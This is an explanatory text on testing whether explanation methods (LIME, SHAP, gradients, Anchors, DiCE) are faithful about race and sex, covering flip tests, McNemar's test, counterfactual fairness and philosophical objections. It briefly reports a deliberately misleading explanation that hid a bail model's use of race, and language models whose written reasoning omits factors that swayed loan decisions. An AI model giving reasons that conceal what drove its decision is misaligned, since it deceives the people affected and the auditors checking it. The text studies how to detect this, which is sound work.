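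Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, produced a failure like this on purpose. Using court records, they built a bail model that relied on race and gender. They also built an explanation of the whole model that left out both and instead cited earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the model did not use. This explanation agreed with the model on 98.2% of test cases. Among law students who saw it, 88% said they would trust the model enough to deploy it, compared with 9.1% of those who saw the model itself. The gap is large, although only 41 students took part, divided among four versions, so each percentage comes from about ten people. Another six students could explore several explanations and ask how the model treats defendants of different races or genders. Only one of the six trusted the model.

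An explanation can agree with a model about every person in a population and still be wrong about which features the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features, one protected and one not, that always have the same value in the population. The model uses the protected feature and the explanation uses the other, so they agree about everyone. A flip test changes only the protected feature, which can change the model's decision but not the explanation's prediction.

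Changing race works as a test here because it creates a person who is not in the population. When a model takes race as a separate input, the change shows how the model uses that input. The objections that such a person is irrelevant, or that nobody can change race and nothing else, therefore have little force. They are more serious when race reaches the model only through proxies such as names and postcodes.

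### What a single flip misses

An applicant in group B with an income of 2 also asks for a loan. The model refuses, and it would refuse the same applicant in group A, where the minimum is 3. The group still matters, because this applicant would need three more points of income to get the loan in group B but only one more in group A. Since the effect of the group depends on income, a tester can find it by flipping the group at several incomes. The decision changes at 3 and 4 but not at 2 or 5.

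A tester who changes protected attributes one at a time can also miss a decision that depends on them, because either attribute may be enough to secure the same outcome. In Darwiche and Hirth's college admissions example, Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. He would still be admitted if he were a woman from the same town, or a man from a poorer one. He would be rejected only if both attributes changed.

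Changing two features at once can also hide an effect that changing one would reveal. Another of their models requires two features to be both present or both absent, so changing one reverses the decision and changing both restores it. Testers interested in race and sex therefore need to change each alone and then both together.

Small effects are easy to miss when the tester sees only decisions. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 600, and the model takes 10 points off the score of everyone in group B. An applicant who would score 650 in group A scores 640 in group B and gets the loan either way. Changing the group changes the decision only for people who would score between 600 and 609 in group A. An explanation that cites the group is accurate for everyone in group B, but for nearly all of them, a test that looks only at decisions would not confirm it. Comparing scores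 avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide how large a difference matters. Galhotra and colleagues leave that decision to experts in the field, who supply a function that measures the distance between two outputs.

### Random answers and McNemar's test

The examples so far assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. But language models' output is usually partly random, so a model may approve an application on one run and refuse it on the next. Suppose a model approves an application 60% of the time in either group. Two runs will differ 48% of the time, whether or not the group is changed between them. If the model instead approves it 60% of the time in group A and 40% in group B, one run of each version will differ 52% of the time. A single pair of runs can therefore hardly distinguish a model that uses the group from one that does not.

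Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Would this change your answer?* by collecting 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, a language model misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if it shifts how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift is 15 points or less. They also exclude edits that change several things at once.

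These cut-offs suit large effects, but protected attributes can have much smaller ones. Arcuschin and colleagues report a language model that approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. Thirty runs per version are too few to detect a gap that small, because a model that approved half the time regardless of group would show a gap of 10 points or more in about half of such comparisons by chance. A tester looking for small effects can instead run many different applications, each in both versions.

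McNemar's test is a standard way to analyse paired yes-or-no results like these. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 applications in both versions. In 910 pairs the decisions match. In 60 the model approves only the group A version, and in 30 only the group B version. If the group had no effect on the approval rate, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and the tester would expect about 45 of each. The test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

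statistic = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

A statistic of 10 or more would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 such experiments, so p is about 0.002.

The 910 matching pairs do not enter the formula. If the tester had run 100,000 pairs and found the same 60 and 30, p would still be 0.002, but the gap in approval rates would be 0.03 percentage points instead of 3. A report should give both p and the gap.

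When few pairs change, the p-value also depends on which version of the test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a medical study with seven changes one way and one the other. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034, below the usual cut-off of 0.05, while an exact calculation gives 0.070. They advise against the exact version because it is too cautious, and recommend subtracting the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, which gives 0.039.

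McNemar's test detects a net advantage for one group, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If changing the group flips 45 of 1,000 decisions in each direction, the statistic is 0 even though 9% of decisions depend on the group. Galhotra and colleagues describe lending software that approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. If a tester ran every applicant in both colours, 21% would get the loan only as purple and 21% only as green, so the test would detect no net advantage. Their own measure, the share of inputs whose output changes, would be 42%, but it also counts random variation. Running each version twice would help identify that variation here, because only the purple decisions could change between runs.

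To connect the test to explanations, Arcuschin and colleagues examine the model's written reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. They report a hidden influence if McNemar's test is significant and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of those pairs. They exclude pairs where the decision stayed the same because those provide no evidence that the factor mattered. The result describes the model's explanations as a whole. When answers are partly random, it cannot identify which of the 60 applicants lost a loan because of their group and which lost it by chance.

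### Faithfulness, fairness and advice

The word "counterfactual" causes some confusion because researchers use it for several questions about what would happen if something were different. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) cites work on "counterfactual fairness" and "counterfactual explanations", alongside the philosopher David Lewis's book *Counterfactuals*. The same changed input can bear on three separate questions: whether an explanation is faithful, whether a decision is fair, and what an applicant would have to change.

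Suppose the lender writes to the refused applicant, "Applicants in group B need an income of 5, and yours is 4." This matches how the model treats group B. If the lender adds that group A needs only 3, the explanation also passes the flip test and is faithful. If the groups are races, the lender has then described in writing a practice that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids. The same letter might describe a lawful credit score if the groups are age bands, since the rules allow some use of age.

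Several of the researchers define their terms in ways that leave that judgement open. Galhotra and colleagues call any effect of a tested characteristic "discrimination", and point out that software for recognising cats should discriminate between cats and dogs. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, and leave the question of whether the shift is inappropriate to a later audit.

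An unchanged decision also does not show that a model is fair. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues give a made-up example of a model that ignores sex. It classifies all four men correctly but wrongly turns down the only woman, so every deserving man gets the good outcome and no deserving woman does. Changing anyone's sex would not change the model's decision, and an explanation that omits sex would be faithful.

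In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) distinguish direct discrimination, which uses the protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, which harms a group without using that attribute. They warn that removing the attribute can increase the influence of its proxies. If the lender removed the group from its inputs but used a postcode that predicts it, flipping the group would change no decisions, but group B could still fare as badly as before.

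The third question is about advice. Papanikou and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the features that alters the model's prediction. DiCE generates such explanations and favours changes people can realistically make, so it should suggest that the refused applicant raise their income rather than change group. But a method that only suggests changes within the applicant's own group will give the same advice whether the lender requires an income of 5 from everyone or only from group B.

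## What do LIME, SHAP, gradients and Anchors imply about a change of race?

What an explanation implies about a change of race depends on how the method computes it. LIME and Anchors can give a definite prediction about the change, while SHAP and gradients give numbers that look like predictions but measure something else.

### LIME

To fit LIME's surrogate g to a model f on altered copies of an input x, Ribeiro and colleagues minimise the sum of an error and a penalty:

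error + penalty = L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L = sum over copies z of π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )²

L is the squared difference between surrogate and model, with each copy weighted by π(z). Ω penalises complexity, usually by capping the number of features. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width the user sets. If changing the group counts as a distance of 1, a copy that differs only in group has a weight of 0.37 when σ is 1, and 0.02 when σ is 0.5.

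The copies come from switching off random parts of the input. In a text, LIME deletes words, so the weight on "woman" describes what happens when the word disappears, which may differ from what happens when it becomes "man". For the lending model, the copies can simply be the six possible cases. Coding approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and giving the cases equal weight, the best straight-line fit is:

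surrogate = 1 + 0.25 × (income − 4) − 0.67 if the applicant is in group B

| Income | Group A: model | Group A: surrogate | Group B: model | Group B: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.58 |

If a total of 0.5 or more counts as approval, the surrogate reproduces all six decisions and therefore predicts every flip correctly. Changing the refused applicant's group raises the total from 0.33 to 1.00, so the surrogate predicts approval.

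The weight of −0.67 is less informative without the rest of the surrogate. It is the average effect of belonging to group B, and applicants with incomes of 3 and 4 are denied the loan because of it, while those with an income of 5 are not. An applicant who sees only a list of weights cannot tell whether belonging to group B changed their own result.

If all the copies come from group B, group membership never varies, so the penalty removes it from the surrogate. The surrogate then wrongly predicts that the refused applicant would also be refused in group A.

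A few copies from group A are enough to restore the weight of −0.67 if the surrogate may use both features. If the cap allows only one and incomes are evenly spread, group is the better choice when those copies carry more than 3/11 (about 27%) of the total weight, and income is better below that. At 10%, the one-feature surrogate amounts to the lender's own rule, "approve if income is 5 or more", even though LIME sampled copies from group A.

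### SHAP

SHAP compares the applicant with a set of background data, such as past applicants. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, score each feature i with its Shapley value, the formula from game theory:

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and S ranges over every set of features that excludes i. In the version that *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* describes as widely used, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others take values from the background data. Variants for correlated features compute this average differently. The same score results from revealing the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much the average output changes when feature i is revealed, and averaging that change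 over every possible order.

With the six lending cases as background, these are the averages for two applicants in group B:

| Features that keep the applicant's values | Refused, income 4 | Approved, income 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Income | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Group | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0 | 1.00 |

With two features there are only two orders. For the refused applicant, revealing the group first lowers the average from 0.67 to 0.33, and revealing it second lowers it from 0.50 to 0:

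group = ½ × (0.33 − 0.67) + ½ × (0 − 0.50) = −0.42

income = ½ × (0.50 − 0.67) + ½ × (0 − 0.33) = −0.25

The scores add up to −0.67, which is the applicant's output of 0 minus the background average. But moving this applicant to group A raises the output by 1, not by 0.42.

The score is smaller than the effect of the flip for two reasons. Half the background already belongs to group B, so half of the comparisons don't change the group. The formula also gives half its weight to comparisons that use someone else's income. That share grows with the number of features. In a model with ten features, only a tenth of the weight for race goes to comparisons that keep the applicant's other nine.

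For the approved applicant, the same calculation gives the group a score of −0.17 and income a score of 0.50. Changing the group would not change the decision, because an income of 5 is enough for approval in either group. A reader who took the scores as forecasts would underestimate the effect of changing the group for the refused applicant and expect an effect for the approved applicant when there is none.

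Running SHAP again on the flipped copy does not isolate the effect of race either. When the refused applicant moves to group A, the score for group rises from −0.42 to +0.42, and the score for income rises from −0.25 to −0.08. The two rises add up to 1, as they should, but SHAP attributes a sixth of the effect of changing group to income, even though the applicant's income did not change.

SHAP's scores depend on the background as much as LIME's depend on the neighbourhood. If only a tenth of the background belongs to group A, the refused applicant's score for the group shrinks to −0.08 and the score for income becomes −0.32, so a notice that gave only the main reason would name income. If all of the background belongs to group B, the group score is 0. If the background contains only the applicant's flipped copy, the group score is −1, which matches the flip test. SHAP can therefore measure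 the effect of a flip, but only if someone chooses the background for that purpose.

SHAP's defenders can reply that it was built to divide credit among features. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early account of the idea, describes the values as a "distribution of credit". Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output, absent features score nothing, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. None of these properties concerns the effect of changing one feature while keeping the rest fixed. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) expresses an attribution as the claim that low income "was relevant for the refusal of the loan". Saying that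 the loan would have been approved with 10,000 euros more is a different type of explanation.

Dividing credit also has an advantage over changing one feature at a time. The group A applicant with an income of 5 would still be approved if either feature alone changed, but SHAP gives each feature 0.17.

But critics object to how SHAP divides credit among features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason for the decision, in the logical sense that Darwiche and Hirth use. The paper proves that irrelevant features can have non-zero scores and that relevant ones can score 0. For the approved applicant in group B, an income of 5 is the only sufficient reason, so the group is irrelevant, yet it scores −0.17. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives an example in which the irrelevant feature has the largest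 score. These results are damaging if a reader takes the scores to mean that a feature helped to settle this decision. They matter less if the reader wants to know how the applicant differs from the average one, though few refused applicants are likely to be asking that.

Experiments suggest that readers can't use SHAP scores to predict how a model's output will move when a feature changes. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tested whether explanations help with such predictions. A program trained on the explanations to simulate a user was right 93% to nearly 100% of the time with LIME, depending on the set-up, and 53% to 65% with SHAP. People recruited online averaged 69% with LIME and 41% with SHAP, which was no better than guessing. A positive SHAP score for a feature doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output.

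### Gradients

The gradient, or slope, with respect to income roughly predicts the effect of a small raise. For a yes-or-no attribute such as group, it describes the effect of a move from 0 to perhaps 0.01, a value no applicant has. The lending model accepts only A or B as the group, so it has no slope with respect to group.

A neural network would give an output for 0.01, but the slope there can be badly misleading. Suppose the probability of approval is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is −6 for an applicant in group B and +6 for the same person in group A. With B coded as 0 and A as 1, the slope at the applicant's position is about 0.03, which suggests that a change of group would add 3 percentage points. The change raises the probability from 0.2% to 99.8%. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, and almost all of the rise happens between 0 and 1, where no applicant is coded.

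Integrated Gradients, a variant of the gradient method, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance moved. If the baseline is the applicant's flipped copy, the result equals the effect of the flip exactly. But the usual baseline sets every feature to 0. An applicant whose group is coded 0 then has the same group as the baseline, so the score for group is 0 however much the model relies on it. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, has the same problem. Swapping the codes for A and B could give this applicant a nonzero score for group, and everyone in the other group would then get 0.

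Han and colleagues call gradient methods invalid for yes-or-no features and recommend LIME, SHAP or occlusion instead. But their formal versions of those three methods make each altered copy of the input by multiplying its features by 0 or 1, so a feature already coded 0 never changes. They also conclude that none of the eight methods they studied suits features with several separate values, and race is often such a feature. Developers usually recode race as a series of yes-or-no columns, but switching off one column without switching on another produces an applicant with no race.

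### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, judge a rule, or anchor, by its precision, the share of the cases it covers that get the same decision, and its coverage, the share of all cases to which it applies. The search starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the most precise candidates. Among rules that very probably have a precision of at least 0.95, it returns the one with the greatest coverage. These are the results for the lending model if the six cases are equally common:

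| Applicant | Anchor | Coverage | Implied effect of changing the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, income 3 or 4 | Group B and income 4 or less | 2/6 | None stated, because the rule no longer applies |
| Group B, income 5 | Income 5 | 2/6 | Still approved, which is correct |
| Group A, any income | Group A | 3/6 | None stated, because the rule no longer applies |

If an anchor leaves out race, its rule still applies after the applicant's race is changed, so the decision should stay the same. If the anchor includes race, the rule no longer applies after the change, so it doesn't predict whether the decision will differ.

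That prediction can be wrong for every applicant it applies to. Suppose group A makes up 4% of applicants. Among people with incomes of 4 or less, the model refuses the 96% in group B and approves the 4% in group A. The rule "income 4 or less" then has a precision of 96%, which passes a 95% threshold. It covers 67% of applicants, against 64% for the rule that also mentions group B, so the search selects the rule without the group. But every applicant refused under this rule would be approved if their group were changed to A. The threshold allows 5% of cases to be exceptions, and all of them can come from one small group.

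This is easy to miss because of how Anchors tests candidate rules. For tabular data, it keeps the features in the rule fixed and copies the others from another person in the dataset. If race is not in the rule, it changes only together with the other copied features, and each race appears in the proportion found in the data.

Two of the anchors that Ribeiro and colleagues found for a model predicting rearrest differ in whether they include race. One predicts no rearrest for people with no previous offences, no prison violations and a crime that was not against property. Because it leaves race out, it implies that race makes almost no difference to the prediction for these people. The other predicts rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five previous offences and a crime that was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair in bail decisions because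 race and gender feature so prominently. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the rule does not show what the model predicts for white men with the same record. Long rules are even weaker evidence that race affects the prediction. On the Adult census dataset, the model gave one man a 57% chance of a high income. His anchor had nine conditions, including being white, because almost any change reversed the prediction.

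Ribeiro and colleagues describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) took this literally and used a logical solver to look for exceptions in boosted-tree models. It found at least one possible exception to 80.5% of the anchors on Adult, 99.7% on a German credit dataset and 3.0% on data from Lending Club, a loan website. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) cites the Adult and Lending Club figures to argue that such explanations cannot be trusted.

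That standard is stricter than Anchors' own, because a single strange combination of features counts as a failure. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) excluded combinations that conflict with patterns in the data. In most of its tests, more than 60% of anchors were then correct, compared with more than 80% of SHAP's explanations and 40% of LIME's. For SHAP and LIME, the features with the largest scores were treated as a rule. None of these checks tested specifically for exceptions caused by race.

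Anchors makes it easier for readers to see when an explanation no longer applies. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases and let them answer "I don't know". After one explanation on Adult, students with anchors made a prediction in 43% of cases and were always right, while students with LIME made one in 89% of cases and were right 68% of the time. After a second explanation on Adult, students did slightly better with LIME. But if an anchor includes race, it no longer applies once a flip test changes race, so the right response is "I don't know".

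### How far the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with these methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results conflicted. They cared whether the methods chose the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Differences in the size of the scores did not worry them, because they considered the sizes impossible to compare.

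Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods. One of their models was a neural network trained on the seven features of the COMPAS data, which include race and sex. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with 20 features, and stronger still for a model that classified news articles, where most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. They were the only methods the researchers could compare on tree-based models, which are common for tabular data, because such models have no gradients.

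A separate group of 25 people chose between conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network. They picked SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7%, often because of a method's reputation or because the result matched their intuition. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave importance only to age and race, and suggested that the data might be biased. Since that method multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, the coding of race may also have affected the result. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two used a measure of faithfulness.

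Han and colleagues describe the methods as local approximations in different neighbourhoods, which explains some of this. Plain gradients use vanishingly small changes, SmoothGrad uses random noise around the input, and Integrated Gradients scales the whole input down towards zero. LIME, SHAP and occlusion all switch features off, but they weight the combinations differently.

Methods that measure the same thing should agree with each other. On a model that is a weighted sum of its features, Han and colleagues found that plain gradients and SmoothGrad recovered the model's weights, while LIME, SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input recovered each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Krishna and colleagues had seen a similar split among the gradient methods on COMPAS. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with Gradient × Input, but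 methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. So at least some of the disagreement arises because the methods correctly measure different things.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could make the results less confusing, but methods that agree with each other can still be wrong about the model. For example, LIME with copies only from group B and SHAP with a background only from group B both give the refused applicant's group a score of 0, so both miss the discrimination.

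### LIME, SHAP and DiCE on census data

Papanikou and colleagues tested whether such explanations can detect bias in practice. They trained random forests to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, using the Adult dataset and newer census data from California and Louisiana. For each demographic group, they explained 100 predictions of each type, such as true positives, but only 50 in Louisiana, where they had less data. They then compared the groups' average scores for race or sex.

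Comparing averages makes sense even for SHAP. In the lending example, the average SHAP score for group membership is +0.33 in group A and −0.33 in group B. The difference of 0.67 equals the share of applicants whose decision changes with their group, because incomes are distributed the same way in both groups. The comparison also requires keeping the signs, since the average absolute score is 0.33 in both groups. Papanikou and colleagues found the same problem on the Adult dataset, where ignoring the signs made the contribution of sex look almost equal for men and women.

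For sex, LIME and SHAP pointed in the same direction on all three datasets, with higher average scores for men. In Louisiana the differences were 0.216 for LIME and 0.194 for SHAP. But on Adult they were 0.132 and only 0.014. The results for race were less consistent:

| White compared with Black | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in the rate of high-income predictions | 0.099 | 0.137 | 0.261 |
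| Difference in LIME score for race | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.095 |
| Difference in SHAP score for race | −0.092 | 0.000 | 0.085 |
| Extra share of Black people whose race DiCE changed | 66 points | 52 points | 62 points |

The first three rows give the figure for white people minus the figure for Black people. The paper's text describes the opposite order for the scores, but its results for sex make sense only in this order. So on Adult, LIME showed almost no difference in the effect of race, and SHAP showed race helping Black people more than white people. DiCE, which searches for changes that would reverse an unfavourable prediction, changed race far more often for Black people than for white people.

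These results contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because the LIME and SHAP figures come from people whom the model predicted to have high incomes, and the DiCE figures from people whom it did not. Leaving people out can distort the comparison. In the lending example, the difference in SHAP scores falls from 0.67 to 0.50 if only approved applicants count, because this excludes the people who were denied a loan because of their group. DiCE could also change several features at once. On Adult, it changed marital status and relationship in almost every case, so a change of race in its suggestions does not show that race alone would have reversed the prediction.

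Papanikou and colleagues also retrained the models without race. The gap in high-income predictions fell from 0.261 to 0.155 in Louisiana but barely changed on Adult, from 0.099 to 0.102. This fits the LIME result that race had little direct effect on predictions for Adult, although the retrained model may have relied more on proxies for race.

Papanikou and colleagues compared the methods by replacing the highest-ranked features with average values in 500 cases and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. All three methods did better than a random ranking, and the researchers conclude that people can trust the explanations to some extent. But a ranking that is wrong about race can still pass this test if it is right about marital status and working hours. Changing only the recorded race and rerunning the random forests would have shown which method was right about race's direct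 effect, but the study did not do this.

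## What counts as changing only race?

In the lending example, a tester changes the group in the record from B to A. A real lender's model will usually have no field for race, but race can still affect its decisions through a proxy. It is then less clear what changing only race would involve.

Suppose a second lender's model uses income and postcode but not the group. The town has two postcodes, North and South. The model approves applicants from North with an income of 3 or more, and applicants from South with an income of 5 or more. Because of past housing segregation, 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in South. Incomes are distributed the same way everywhere. The model rejects an applicant in group B who lives in South and has an income of 4. Would it have approved the same applicant if they had been in group A?

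### Three ways to make the change

The flip test makes an attribute edit, which changes the recorded group and nothing else. The lender may keep the group on file, but it is not an input to the model. The model's inputs, an income of 4 and the postcode South, are the same before and after the edit, so it outputs a refusal both times.

A causal counterfactual also changes whatever the group affects, which requires assumptions about causes. Suppose a housing score, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, stands for everything apart from the group that affects where a person lives. People in group B live in South if their score is below 0.8, and people in group A if it is below 0.2. The applicant is in group B and lives in South, so their score is between 0 and 0.8. In group A, they would live in South only if their score was below 0.2, which is a quarter of that range. So there is a 75%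 chance that they would have lived in North and received the loan.

A matched comparison uses real people. Among group A applicants with an income of 4, 80% live in North and get the loan. But if the tester also matches on postcode, all the matches live in South and the model rejects them.

| Method | Who stands for the applicant in group A | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute edit | The same record with a different group | 0% |
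| Causal counterfactual | The same person, who might have lived elsewhere | 75% |
| Comparison matched on income | Group A applicants with an income of 4 | 80% |
| Comparison matched on income and postcode | Group A applicants in South with an income of 4 | 0% |

The 75% and 80% figures differ because the applicant's address is evidence of a low housing score, while the matched applicants are ordinary members of group A.

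Changing only the group correctly shows that the model does not use it. The explanation "your income is below 5 and you live in South" would pass any test that changes the model's inputs. Changing the postcode reveals that "your income is below 5" is incomplete, but changing the group cannot. A tester who suspects a proxy therefore has to change the proxy too. Finding the proxies can be hard. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) lists height and zip code as examples, and adds that even study time or earlier health care can depend on protected attributes.

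### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, made the causal counterfactual into a definition of fairness. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person, its prediction would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

P( Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a )

Ŷ is the prediction, A is the protected attribute and X is the person's other features. A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and recalculating everything that depends on it, while holding fixed the person's background factors, such as the housing score. The equation must hold for every prediction y and every possible value a′.

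Both sides of the equation start from the same facts about the actual person, X = x and A = a. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* misprints the last term on the right as A = a′, which turns the definition into a comparison with other people who share the same features but already belong to the other group. Kusner and colleagues stress that their definition differs substantially from such a comparison.

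To do the calculation, the tester infers the background factors from what is known about the person, changes the attribute, and works out the new features and prediction. For the refused applicant, this means narrowing the housing score to between 0 and 0.8, changing the group to A, and working out the new postcode and decision. The chance of approval is 0 on the left side of the equation and 0.75 on the right, so the lender's model is not counterfactually fair.

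An attribute edit and a causal counterfactual can also give opposite results. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. As a made-up version, let a driver's liking for red be their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to group B. Here is how two pricing rules respond when a driver moves from group B to group A:

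| Price | Attribute edit | Causal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × liking for red | No change | Falls by 100 |
| 100 × (liking for red, minus 1 if in group B) | Rises by 100 | No change |

The rule that ignores the group charges group B more for the same driving, and the rule that uses the group corrects for this. An explanation of the corrected price would still be incomplete if it left out the group. The attribute edit is therefore better for testing whether an explanation matches the pricing rule, while the causal counterfactual is better for testing whether the rule is fair.

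A causal counterfactual depends on assumptions that may not be testable with the data. Suppose that where someone would live as a member of one group tells us nothing about where they would live as a member of the other. This assumption fits the same records as the housing score, but under it the applicant's chance of approval is 80% rather than 75%. If discrimination at work had also lowered the applicant's income from 5 to 4, the chance would be 100%. Which attributes to change is also debatable. Kusner and colleagues say that if a mother's race is a cause of her child's race, it should also count as a protected attribute.

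### Is race something a tester can change?

Some philosophers and legal scholars think these methods share a deeper mistake. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) criticises the idea that researchers can detect discrimination by treating race like a drug given to one of two otherwise identical people. The problem is not that nobody can change a person's race, since researchers can send employers the same application under different names, and in a 1984 comedy sketch Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and gets a newspaper for free.

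Kohler-Hausmann objects that there is no such thing as race alone for a researcher to isolate. Race is a social category produced by a history that includes slavery and segregation, and it affects what everything else on an application means. Suppose a Black applicant and a white applicant both list a high-school diploma. Because states neglected Black schools, an employer may assume that the two diplomas represent different educations. The researcher could instead name a mostly white school or an integrated one, or give a test score, but each of these has its own associations. Similarly, a man and a woman who wear identical skirts to an interview differ as candidates in more than their sex.

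Kohler-Hausmann still accepts these experiments as evidence of discrimination. In this view, they are convincing because of a widely shared moral judgement that people with those credentials should be treated alike.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the objection to causal diagrams, which assume that one causal link can change while the others stay the same (modularity). They compare sex and race to being Catholic. Going to Mass is part of what Catholicism is, not an effect of being Catholic. If all Catholics gave up Mass for Saturday services at a temple, being Catholic would no longer mean the same thing or have the same effects.

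Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, but women applied more often to the competitive departments, and the gap vanished within departments. The usual causal diagram shows sex as a cause of department choice. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, not a separate effect of sex. If they are right, living in South might be part of what it means to belong to group B, and the causal model of the town, which shows it as a consequence of group membership, would be wrong.

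In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart object to explanations such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." They argue that such a sentence makes sense only if race is a biological trait that could differ while everything else about Nora stayed the same, and they reject that view of race. They also point out that we can imagine many versions of a non-Latina Nora and have no neutral way to decide which is most similar to the real one. They want developers to state which conception of race and which standard of similarity they use.

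In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) defend causal models with the example of a bird trained to peck at red objects. It pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson, and also because the object is red. Changing an object from red to blue always means changing one particular shade to another. In the same way, changing race always means changing some of the things that make it up, such as a name or a social position. Researchers have to specify what those things are, and others can then challenge their choice.

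Two other papers try to avoid the objection. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) questions the assumption, shared by both sides, that finding an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes keeping the person's race the same and imagining a world without an unjust process, such as segregation. It also considers the objection that removing segregation would change nearly everything else about society.

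A test of an explanation can avoid most of this dispute, because it needs only a well-defined change to the model's input. If the input has a field for the group, a tester needs no theory of race to change B to A and rerun the model. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for explanations, makes the general point that faithfulness is relative to the model being explained, even if that model relies on spurious correlations. In Kohler-Hausmann's diploma example, a tester can find out whether a model gives a diploma less weight for Black applicants by changing the recorded race of applicants with and without diplomas.

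This reply works for claims about inputs. "The decision would have been the same if the group field had contained A" is true or false no matter what race is. But an applicant who reads "your race made no difference" will probably think it refers to their life rather than a database field. For the lender that uses postcodes, that sentence is true of the field but quite possibly false of the applicant.

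The reply also doesn't help when the input has no field for race. The tester then has to decide whether changing a name, a college or a postcode counts as changing race, which the philosophers disagree about. Reporting the exact change is safer, because a statement like "Changing the postcode from South to North reversed the decision" is true under any theory of race.

### Records that resemble nobody

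Even a well-defined edit can produce a record unlike any in the model's training data. If one field gives a person's sex and another describes them as a husband, changing only the sex from male to female creates a female husband, a combination that hardly ever appears in census records from the 1990s. Training does little to determine the model's output for such a record, so a second model trained on the same data might agree with the first about almost every real applicant and still respond differently to this edit. The flip test could then detect an effect of sex that no applicant will experience.

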